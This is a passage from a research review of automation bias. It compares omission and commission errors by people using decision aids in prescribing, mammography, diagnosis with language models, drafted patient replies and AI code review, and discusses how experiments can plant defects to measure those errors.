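A single earlier failure cut the error rate from 20% (9 of 44) to 5% (2 of 44). It also reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust returned. Asking people how much they trust an aid is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether they check it.

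A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't significantly raise the error rate. Students who had seen no failure accepted the wrong diagnosis less often after 20 correct ones than after five (three people against six), but numbers this small are weak evidence. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits that take months or years to develop at work may not appear within a few hours in a laboratory.

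The rates also vary widely between versions of this task. The most automated aid misled 36% of its users in the first experiment, but only 20% of those in the second who had never seen it fail. The second group had an extra practice session, which may have helped. Two earlier experiments that Manzey ran with other colleagues produced rates of 21% and 75%.

### The attentional account

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in their 2010 review that most of these errors have one cause. A person has limited attention to divide between the aid, the raw readings and other tasks. How much goes to the readings depends on the person, the aid and the situation, including how many other tasks there are. As long as the aid works, giving the readings less attention saves effort and does no harm, so the habit strengthens. Noticing a failure weakens it. If the aid fails while attention to the readings is low,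 the person misses a problem the aid doesn't report or follows the aid's wrong advice.

Several results fit this account well. Skitka's students showed no preference for the computer when both sources were in plain view, and the same beliefs about the aid were associated with both omission and commission errors. In the life-support task, one early failure led students to check more and make fewer errors. In the second experiment, 11 students accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Ten of them had skipped a reading or couldn't report what they had opened, so there was only one clear case of discounting.

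Less evidence supports the idea that the habit keeps strengthening while the aid works. The longer run of correct diagnoses didn't produce more errors. In the first life-support experiment, students opened fewer readings as time went on, but they still opened about 94% of those they needed. The readings they dropped were useful but not necessary, so up to that point their checking had become more efficient rather than more careless.

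It is also unclear how people use any attention the aid frees. If they use it for other work, they should do that work better. Skitka's aided students steered no better than the unaided ones and found the task just as hard. In the life-support task, users of the most automated aid became better at remembering to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, but no group reacted faster to a signal they had to click. Both tasks may be too crude to detect a modest shift of attention, or people may sometimes use the freed attention for nothing in particular.

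A more basic problem is that the account is difficult to refute. Under it, a student who never opens a reading has withdrawn attention from it, and so has a student who opens it but remembers it wrongly. The only clear evidence against the account would be someone who can describe the contradiction and still follows the aid, and people may not want to admit to an experimenter that they did this. The 11 students in the first experiment who opened everything never had to answer the questions about what they had seen, so some of them could have been discounting the readings.

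The life-support experiments also tested only commission errors. Their aid always gave a diagnosis and the alarm always sounded, so there were no opportunities for omission errors. The evidence that both errors share a cause comes largely from Skitka's flight task, and her study of two-person crews complicates that claim, because a warning about both errors reduced only commission errors. The account seems to describe many commission errors well, but there is much less evidence that omission errors work the same way.

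### Aids that miss and aids that raise false alarms

Research on warning systems treats people's responses to an alarm and to its absence as two separate behaviors. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, uses a smoke detector as an example. Leaving the building when it goes off is compliance, and staying when it is quiet is reliance. Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors, so an aid's record of false alarms and misses could make one error more common and the other less common.

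Earlier experiments had found that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. The reason was uncertain, partly because false alarms tend to be more noticeable than misses. For example, a person may never find out that a detector missed a fire. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) therefore made the two failures equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, where 68 people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. According to Yamani, who worked on the study, the aid was either always right or right 70% of the time, and one of the 70% versions mostly missed conflicts while another mostly raised false alarms.

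Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid mostly missed conflicts or mostly raised false alarms, but people complied more with the aid that mostly missed conflicts and relied on it less. Overall trust was about the same for both aids, so it can't explain this pattern, and neither can a difference in how noticeable the failures were. Yamani adds that trust accounted statistically for the effect of the aid's failures on compliance but not for their effect on reliance. The two behaviors seem to depend on partly different things, which makes it harder to explain both human errors with a single cause.

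As in the mine-hunting task, a perfectly attentive person who followed the odds would show the same pattern, so it isn't necessarily a bias. Compliance and reliance rates also include cases where the aid is right, so they can't be read as error rates.

Lower reliance doesn't guarantee fewer accidents either. Suppose one aid misses 5 conflicts and its users overlook 80% of them, while another misses 15 and its more watchful users overlook 40%. The second group has half the omission error rate of the first but overlooks six conflicts instead of four.

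Yamani acknowledges that an error rate of about 30% is unrealistically high. People who see an aid fail that often can learn within minutes whether to distrust it when it sounds an alarm or when it doesn't.

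## What did the studies of prescribing and mammography find?

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues compared how often the same people made omission and commission errors with and without an aid. Skitka's flight task had no baseline for commission errors, and the life-support task gave no opportunity for omission errors.

The participants were 120 students in the last two years of an Australian medical degree. Each worked through nine scenarios on a simulated hospital prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three scenarios the system had no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three, it raised an alert only when a student entered the dangerous medicine. In each of the remaining three, it raised no alert about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about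 a safe one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% (159 of 324) | 8.3% (28 of 338) | 77.8% (277 of 356) | 28.7 points |
| Withheld the safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% (24 of 324) | 5.3% (18 of 338) | 64.3% (229 of 356) | 56.9 points |

The excess error is about twice as large for commission errors as for omission errors, but much of the gap comes from different baseline error rates. The missing alert produced 56% of the possible extra omission errors, and the false alert produced 61% of the possible extra commission errors. By that measure, students deferred to a missing alert almost as readily as to a false one.

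Correct alerts reduced omission errors by 40.8 points, while missing alerts increased them by 28.7. If students always responded as they did here, the system would reduce omission errors overall as long as it caught more than about 41% of dangers. The harm from false alerts had no comparable benefit to offset it, because students rarely withheld the safe medicine when they worked without the system.

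Lyell and colleagues also report that incorrect alerts raised the total number of prescribing errors of all kinds by 86.6%, from 320 to 597. They had excluded more scenarios from the condition without alerts, so the rise per scenario was smaller.

A missing alert seems to have mattered less for wrong doses than for unsuitable drugs or drug interactions. Students missed about twice as many unsuitable drugs (116 against 57) and drug interactions (60 against 28) when an alert was missing as when they worked without alerts, but only about a third more wrong doses (72 against 55). Wrong doses may be easier to notice without help, or students may have been missing most of them even without alerts.

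### The commission baseline and its limit

For each scenario, the researchers chose in advance which safe medicine the false alert would name, so they could count how often students without alerts left out that same medicine.

This baseline depended on the length of the list. Without alerts, students left out the safe medicine in 3.3% of the short scenarios and 12.5% of the long ones, presumably because one medicine is easier to overlook among eight than among three. After a false alert, the rates were 69.2% and 64.2%. The increase over the baseline was therefore 65.8 percentage points in short scenarios and 51.7 in long ones, but about two thirds of that difference came from the higher baseline in long scenarios. Using one baseline for both lengths would have misjudged how much the false alert contributed.

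The more serious limit is that every scenario with incorrect alerts contained both failures, so neither rate measures the effect of one failure by itself. A student who accepted the false alert may have concluded that the system had found the problem and stopped looking, which would raise the omission rate. Anyone who noticed that there was never more than one dangerous medicine had a good reason to stop. A student who looked up the medicine in the false alert and found it safe may have begun to distrust the system and checked the rest of the list, which would lower the omission rate.

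The totals imply that students made both errors in at least 150 of the 356 scenarios, so the patient received the dangerous medicine and not the safe one. This overlap doesn't show that one error led to the other, since unrelated errors at these rates would occur together in about 178 scenarios. An experimenter would need some scenarios with only a missing alert and others with only a false alert to separate the two errors.

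### Interruptions, longer lists and checking

Neither interruptions nor longer scenarios had a detectable effect on automation bias. Interruptions appeared while students were viewing drug information and required them to gather three facts and calculate a dose before continuing. When the alerts were incorrect, interrupted students made about as many omission errors as uninterrupted ones. Their commission error rate was 9.7 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.01). Students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in the longer scenarios, which contained 17 pieces of information instead of six.

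These null results are weak evidence. Lyell and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 25 points or more, so they could have missed an effect half that size. After an interruption, students returned to a partly completed order still on the screen, which would have reminded them what they were doing. The interruption analysis also leaves out 62 scenarios in which no interruption occurred, probably because the student never looked anything up. The longer scenarios don't seem to have made the danger harder to find. Without alerts, students missed it in 48.3% of them, compared with 45.8% of the short ones.

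The reasons students gave for overriding alerts are more informative about how they checked. Those who overrode a false alert often wrote that there was no real problem, and many referred to the drug information. Those who overrode a correct alert often wrote what the medicine was for, or that the patient took it regularly, neither of which makes it safe. Some students gave these same reasons for overriding a false alert. In a count of errors, they appear to have caught the mistake, but the same reasoning would have led them to override a correct alert.

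In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found that checking less is related to making more errors.

### Cancers that the software does not mark

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancer, and the reader judges what they are.

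*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) draws on several years of research into software used in reading mammograms. Earlier studies had concluded that, on average, the software either helped readers or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others, which an average can conceal. The software could affect readers even when they reported mistrusting it.

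They therefore object to calling the problem "over-reliance" or "complacency", because these words suggest a careless operator and imply that training is the cure. They describe three ways in which a missing mark can lead a reader to miss a cancer:

- The reader searches less of the image, or stops sooner.
- The reader finds the suspicious area and decides to recall the woman, but changes her mind because the software hasn't marked it. The instructions for the software forbade this, since its marks were meant only to draw attention.
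- The reader demands stronger signs of cancer before recalling anyone for an unmarked area. She never reverses a decision, because she waits for the marks before making one.

The third can be rational. A screening program can handle only so many recalls, and software that prompts more of them gives readers a reason to be stricter elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 women have the same ambiguous feature and 100 of them have cancer. The software marks 90 of the cancers and 270 of the 900 harmless features. Of the 640 women whose features are unmarked, only ten, or 1.6%, have cancer. A reader who recalls women with a risk of at least 10% would recall all 1,000 unaided. With the software, she could reasonably decide not to recall the 640, but she would then miss ten cancers that she would otherwise have caught. On a test set with many unmarked cancers, she would appear badly biased, even though her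 rule makes sense in her clinic.

Software can also cause readers to miss cancers even when they don't rely on it. False marks take time to examine, so a tired or hurried reader may not finish searching. A reader may also dismiss a correctly marked cancer because the marks around it are obviously false. Alberdi and colleagues say that their mammography research strongly supports the idea that software can worsen decisions even when it is right. A comparison limited to cases where the software failed would leave out those errors.

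*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a law article from 2024, describes a mammography study with evidence for two of these mechanisms. Some readers had become less vigilant and so overlooked cancers that the software had missed. When an image was ambiguous, readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance that they didn't need to recall the woman.

*MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls this reassurance "AI Omission Trust" and describes the problem as "almost entirely overlooked". That is an overstatement, given the work of Skitka and Alberdi. But its prediction that missing alerts become more dangerous as clinicians trust a system more is worth testing.

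### A study that scores both errors

Few recent clinical studies compare both kinds of error with unaided performance. Taib, Partridge and colleagues did so in *Automation bias in action* (2026) with ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

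The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set. The system missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 other cases. The table shows the readers' median sensitivity and specificity as error rates.

| Reader's error | Without AI | With AI | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI had missed | 29% | 61% | 32 points |
| Recalled a woman without cancer whom the AI had flagged | 79% | 61% | −18 points |

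The AI's misses more than doubled omission errors, but its false alarms were accompanied by fewer wrong recalls. In the prescribing experiment, false alerts increased errors more than missed alerts did. The results differ partly because the mammogram readers already recalled most of the women the AI wrongly flagged at baseline, so wrong recalls could not increase much.

That doesn't explain why the rate fell. One possibility is that readers recalled fewer women in the second round, both with and without cancer, which would produce more missed cancers and fewer wrong recalls. The unaided round always came first, so practice or memory of the cases could have contributed. Readers might also have become more reluctant to recall women because they had the AI, which is the third mechanism that Alberdi and colleagues describe. The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly provide a way to test this,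 because a general reluctance to recall would lower the detection of those cancers too, while relying on the AI's marks would not.

The eye-tracking data suggest that less searching is only part of the explanation. On cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Their gaze rate fell by 6%, while their sensitivity fell by 45%. The small average change could hide a failure to look at the one place that mattered, but readers may also have looked at the cancer and judged it less suspicious because the AI had not marked it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a general change in how people read during the second round.

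Reading times give some support to the idea that marks use up attention. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, and those with none took 25. Cases that attract many marks may be more complicated, so the marks may not account for the whole nine-second difference.

The composition of the test set makes the 32 points a poor estimate for ordinary screening. If the AI placed no marks on the cancers it missed, unmarked cases were slightly more likely to be cancers (14 of 20, or 70%) than marked cases (26 of 40, or 65%). In a real screening program, nearly all unmarked images are normal, and readers who expected the same in the experiment would have done badly even if they were careful.

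### Wrong suggestions and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of suggested diagnoses rather than marked areas. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, which was wrong for 12 of the last 40 images.

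| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The radiologists always had a suggestion, so these differences don't measure excess errors. Some of the accuracy in the first column may be due to the suggestions. If an inexperienced radiologist would have classified 60% of the images correctly alone, a wrong suggestion lowered her accuracy by 40 points, not the full 60.

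The accuracy figures also combine AI suggestions that overstated the danger with ones that understated it. Dratsch and colleagues give a separate measure of bias for suggestions that were too high. Inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on it, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

Even a complete breakdown by direction wouldn't separate omission from commission errors, because the AI always gives an answer, as the system did in the West Point task. A radiologist who misses a cancer because the AI suggested a harmless category has therefore made a commission error.

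In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiography, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points over all images but fell by 3.4 on images that showed disease, which suggests that they missed more disease after seeing the AI's decisions. The study has a similar limit, though, because a wrong verdict of "normal" is a false statement rather than a missing one.

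*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested the effect of false marks against a proper baseline. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the shape of an artery as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it, a drop of 40 percentage points. For moderately experienced readers, the drop was about 13 points. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

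Together with the results from Taib's readers, this raises the possibility that experience protects people better from false marks than from missing ones. An expert can recognize that a marked artery is harmless, but a missing mark gives her nothing to examine. The AI's misses strongly affected the readers in the mammography study despite their many years of experience, but that study had no inexperienced group for comparison and used a different kind of image. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies, in which experienced clinicians often seemed to gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, but not consistently.

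### How general the pattern is

Systematic reviews show that automation bias is widespread, but they provide much less evidence on the relative size of omission and commission errors. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on the subject with a focus on healthcare. A summary on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026) reports that the review covered 74 studies and that wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

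The 26% increase is relative, not a rise of 26 percentage points. It would raise omission errors in the prescribing experiment from a baseline of 49.1% to about 62%, and commission errors from 7.4% to about 9%. Omission errors actually rose by 58% in relative terms, while commission errors became nearly nine times as common, so a single pooled figure for "incorrect decisions" can't represent both.

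Omission and commission errors both occur in tasks that make quite different demands. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in single tasks, although many researchers had believed it appeared only when people were doing several things at once, as in Skitka's flight task. These single tasks usually involved diagnosis and made the aid's answer difficult to check. But they also found that studies differed widely in how they reported the bias, and that few tested it statistically against a control condition.

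None of these experiments shows that AI makes screening worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two specialists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% under standard reading. If readers had missed many cancers because the AI hadn't marked them, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds. The rate was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, although that difference could be chance. Readers may still have missed some cancers that they would have caught alone, but these can't be counted because nobody read the same images both ways.

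## What do people miss in text and code written by a language model?

Prescribing alerts and marks on mammograms comment on a decision or an image that exists without them. A language model often writes the document itself, and a person reads it and signs it off. Software developers also use models as AI reviewers, which look for defects in code before a developer merges it, that is, adds it to the shared version of a program. The two errors carry over to both uses:

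| What the model puts out | What the person does | The person's error |
|---|---|---|
| A draft reply with double the prescribed dose | The doctor sends it | Commission error |
| A draft reply without the warfarin warning | The doctor sends it without adding the warning | Omission error |
| A code review that doesn't mention a bug | The developer merges the bug | Omission error |
| A code review that objects to sound code | The developer changes the code | Commission error |

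The same bug, causing the same failure, can count as an omission error or a commission error depending on who wrote it. If a colleague wrote the faulty line and the AI reviewer overlooked it, the developer who merges it makes an omission error. If the model wrote the line, the developer who accepts it makes a commission error, as long as a test or a specification would have exposed the bug.

An AI reviewer can also miss a bug and give false assurance that the code is correct. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which tests AI reviewers, not people, describes a function with a planted bug in how it interpolates rates (estimates a rate that lies between known ones). In all five runs, the AI review objected to an assumption about sorting and declared the code correct. A developer who believed that verdict and merged the bug would make a commission error, but a researcher who recorded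 only whether the review mentioned the bug would score it as an omission error. The objection about sorting might also take up time in which the developer could have found the bug.

### When the draft is the only cue

In the older experiments, people could see when the aid had flagged nothing. Skitka's students watched their gauges with or without a prompt on the screen, and the students in the prescribing experiment either got an alert or didn't. A draft has no such signal, so a reply that lacks the warfarin warning looks the same as a reply to a patient who doesn't need one.

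Omission errors are harder to count with drafts written by a language model than with alerting systems. Each hazard an alerting system misses creates one opportunity for an omission error, but any draft leaves out nearly everything a doctor could say. Researchers have to decide before the experiment which missing statements matter. False statements are easier to count because they are in the text.

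The no-aid control also changes, because without a draft the doctor writes her own reply, which may be two sentences long and leave out the warning and much else. Scorers then have to look for the same few facts in texts that otherwise have little in common.

People can respond differently to a warning system's alarms and to its silence, as the drone monitors did. Someone who sends a model's draft unchanged does two things at once: they comply with what it states and rely on it to have left out nothing needed. A study can separate the two, as with the prescribing alerts, by using drafts that each contain only one kind of defect, along with otherwise identical drafts that have no defects.

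Correcting the dose also takes less work, since the doctor only has to change a number. Adding the warning means writing a sentence and perhaps looking up which blood test to order. A hurried doctor might notice both defects and fix only the dose.

Fluent prose may make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that confident, well-written text conveys more certainty than its content deserves, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Researchers could do so by planting the same defect in a polished draft and a clumsy one.

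### Four ways to get defects into a draft

The most realistic defects are ones that a model has already made. Fox and colleagues draw on a companion census of three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Two of the three products made an error that an experimenter might never think to invent, recording a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations.

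Most of the work in collecting real errors is verifying them. The census's checks confirmed only about 10% of the suspected failures and about 6% of the suspected omissions. A physician on the team reviewed ten omissions that the checks had rejected and found none that should have counted, but couldn't judge two of them without seeing more of the note. Researchers who collect real errors also have to accept whatever mix the model produces. A note may contain several defects, and it has no defect-free version unless somebody repairs it.

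Editing a good output by hand gives much more control over the defect, and the original serves as the error-free version for comparison. But the edit may not fit the text around it. If someone doubles a dose but leaves the number of tablets for the week unchanged, the text contradicts itself in a way that a model's own mistake might not. People also tend to plant the errors that come to mind. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with software developers, tried to avoid this by injecting flaws representative of the problems that code reviewers usually find.

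A third method is to instruct a model to make the error. The error is then in the model's own style, and the rest of the text is usually consistent with it. This method also costs little. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, argues that language models make large, affordable experiments possible because they can write realistic clinical cases. But a model may put the error in the wrong place, add a second one or hedge the first, so someone has to check every output. The breast imaging team used a consensus review for its synthetic cases. The team also acknowledges that the study was less realistic because the doctors read descriptions of findings instead of interpreting images. The errors a model makes on request may also differ from those it makes unprompted.

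Researchers can also script the replies and let participants believe that a working system produced them, which is called a Wizard of Oz study. Every participant sees the same words in the same place, which live models can't guarantee. The method suits tasks where the participant only has to accept or reject a suggestion, but it works poorly for conversation because a participant who doubts an answer can't ask a scripted system to explain or reconsider it. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a related point about the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. Such an experiment measures how people respond to advice they attribute to an AI, which may differ from how they treat a tool they use every day.

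Researchers can combine these methods by building a script from errors that a model really made. This keeps most of the control and recovers some of the realism.

### Physicians with a flawed model to consult

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could also use the usual reference sources.

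One group of 22 participants got the model's recommendations unmodified. The other 22 got recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately put errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
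|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, although the two groups received different advice on only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases that contained them, and the rate of correct first choices by about 37. The effect on people who read the bad advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

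Even so, the trial can't measure excess error, because both groups had advice. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, part of the gap may come from the good advice helping rather than the bad advice doing harm. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, since everyone received it.

The planted errors were commission defects, judging by the trial's registration. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of that registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes "deliberately flawed diagnostic information" and calls the altered advice "Recommendations with Hallucinations". It also says that trained doctors should be able to identify the errors, so following the flawed advice was a commission error.

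Omission and commission errors are harder to separate in a list of possible diagnoses than in a dose. A list that ranks a wrong disease first may also leave out the right one. A physician who accepts that list makes both errors, believing something false and failing to add what is missing, and researchers can't tell from a single score for the whole answer which error caused the harm. An experimenter could separate them by planting one list that ranks a wrong disease first but includes the right one lower down, and another whose only defect is that it leaves out the right one.

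The preprint describes the control group's advice as error-free, but the registration says only that it contained no deliberate errors. If ChatGPT-4o made mistakes on the three cases that the researchers altered, the control group did worse than it would have with perfect advice, and the trial understates the effect. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrollment of 50, six more than the preprint's abstract reports, which could matter in a trial this small.

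### Drafted replies to patients

The study of patient messages by Biro and colleagues included both omissions and objective errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught both at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues contrast this with AI reviewers, which do much worse on omissions, but they call the comparison only indicative because the tasks and texts differed.

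The result seems to conflict with *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, which suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what isn't there. One possible explanation is that researchers choose omissions serious enough to count as harmful, and a doctor is more likely to miss a trivial gap than a dangerous one. False statements in a fluent draft may also be harder to spot than people assume.

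The sample is too small to establish that physicians catch the two types of defect at equal rates. Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts give 80 chances to catch a defect. If two of the drafts had been of each type, catching a quarter of one type and a third of the other would mean 10 and about 13 catches out of 40. Numbers this close could easily occur even if the rates in the population differed considerably. According to PcMED Project, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the defect in each of the four drafts, so no single easy draft raised the average for its type.

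Equal catch rates would also not mean that the drafts added equal numbers of both errors, because physicians writing from scratch might well leave out a warning but would hardly ever invent the false statement. The study had no group that wrote replies without a draft, so the number of errors the drafts added is unknown.

According to PcMED Project's summary, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Still, open eagerness to skip checks probably had little to do with the low catch rate.

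Human review sometimes works well. *For the record* cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often substitutes a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which gives the reader a cue that a fluent language model's mistakes may lack.

In ordinary work, clinicians can also ignore a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks, during which they sent 919 replies. They started 58% of these from the draft and the rest from a blank page. Only 227 replies, which is 43% of those started from the draft and about a quarter of the total, used more than a tenth of the draft's text.

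One draft and its edited version from that study show how much a clinician may change. A patient with norovirus asked about a stool test. The draft said the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending the sample after that. The clinician kept the three-week figure but told the patient to wait four weeks, and added what would happen if the result was high. Someone who rewrites a draft as freely as this has more chances to notice a gap than someone who only reads it and clicks to accept.

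An experiment that gives every participant a draft exaggerates how often people depend on one, though it may still be a fair test of what happens when they do. A clinician who reads a draft and then writes the reply from scratch may still depend on the draft to decide what the reply should cover.

### Checking values that an AI has filled in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants that used a scripted AI and a much simpler task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a value above it, supposedly from an AI, for one year and one category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity. Participants had to say whether the value was correct.

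The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. They modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with the same material in earlier work:

| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or the wrong category | About 77% |
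| A number that breaks the task's rules for what counts | 31% |

All of these are commission defects, because the AI always supplied a value. In an omission version, the AI would leave out one figure when asked to list every emissions figure in a table.

Another table in the experiment suggests that the 31% does not reflect strong deference to the AI. The AI's value in that table was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. If they had simply been accepting the AI's values, most would have judged this one correctly. They seem to have misunderstood the rules in both cases and would probably have made many of the same mistakes without an AI, but the experiment had no control condition without one to confirm this.

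In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the other half only had to click "incorrect". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the group that had to type values corrected fewer wrong suggestions. But that group also rejected fewer correct ones. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong, without making them worse at telling the two apart. The same shift could still do harm in a hospital, where missing an error may be much worse than making an unnecessary correction.

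Attitudes toward AI mattered more than any of the experimental changes. Participants who disliked AI and automation caught more wrong values and rejected more correct ones, and they were more accurate overall. That advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a skeptic catches 75% of wrong values and accepts 65% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 65% and accepts 75%. If four in seven values are wrong, the skeptic is slightly more accurate, at 71% against 69%, but if one in ten is wrong, she is clearly less accurate, at 66% against 74%. Also, more than half of the participants have no attitude scores because they had not taken the earlier survey.

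In the annotation task, the first three values were all wrong for half of the participants and all correct for the other half. This had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven values, whereas one early failure made the students in the life-support experiments much more careful. However, participants in the annotation task don't seem to have been told whether their answers were right, so anyone who overlooked the first errors had no reason to become suspicious.

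The life-support students who caught the aid's mistake slowed down when it appeared, but the annotators spent about the same time on wrong values as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds). They also took the same time whether they judged a value rightly or wrongly. Checking a number against a table may take about as long whether or not the number is correct. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference.

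### Developers and AI-written code

Code seems well suited to planted defects because a test can show whether a bug is there. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 developers did 72 reviews of Python or Java programs with injected flaws. Some reviewed the code unaided. Others started from a review written by ChatGPT and could discard its comments, reword them or add their own.

The ready-made review strongly influenced what the developers did. The only significant difference in what they found was that developers given the ChatGPT review reported more low-severity issues. There was no sign that the review made them miss serious issues, but with 72 reviews across three conditions, or about 24 each, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

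This design has the unaided baseline that most studies of generated text lack, and it could separate the two errors fairly easily. For omission errors, researchers would compare how often developers with and without ChatGPT's review found the injected flaws it didn't mention. For commission errors, they would count how many of ChatGPT's mistaken comments developers kept, and how often unaided developers made the same mistaken comments.

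Opportunities for both omission and commission errors are probably common in real projects. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared reviews by ChatGPT-4, now an old model, with 739 comments that human reviewers had made on 240 proposed changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that the humans had found, so a developer who assumed that code was fine when ChatGPT didn't comment on it would have missed the rest. ChatGPT also recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the humans did. About 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems. The other 60% may include comments that were true but trivial, and only a wrong comment creates an opportunity for a commission error.

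Reviewers' expectations about a language model may change what they look for in code it has written. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they read files with and without a label saying that a language model had written them. Participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in the labelled code but more problems with quality and consistency. Those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. One test manager with six years' experience, who reported trusting model-written code more than human-written code, read both kinds from top to bottom in much the same way but spent longer on the labelled parts.

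If trusting reviewers search mainly for untidy code, they will tend to miss a logical error but catch an inconsistent variable name. An experiment that plants only one of these could make trust look dangerous or harmless, depending on the defect. Reading time would also be a poor guide, because a reviewer can spend longer on a file while looking for the wrong thing.

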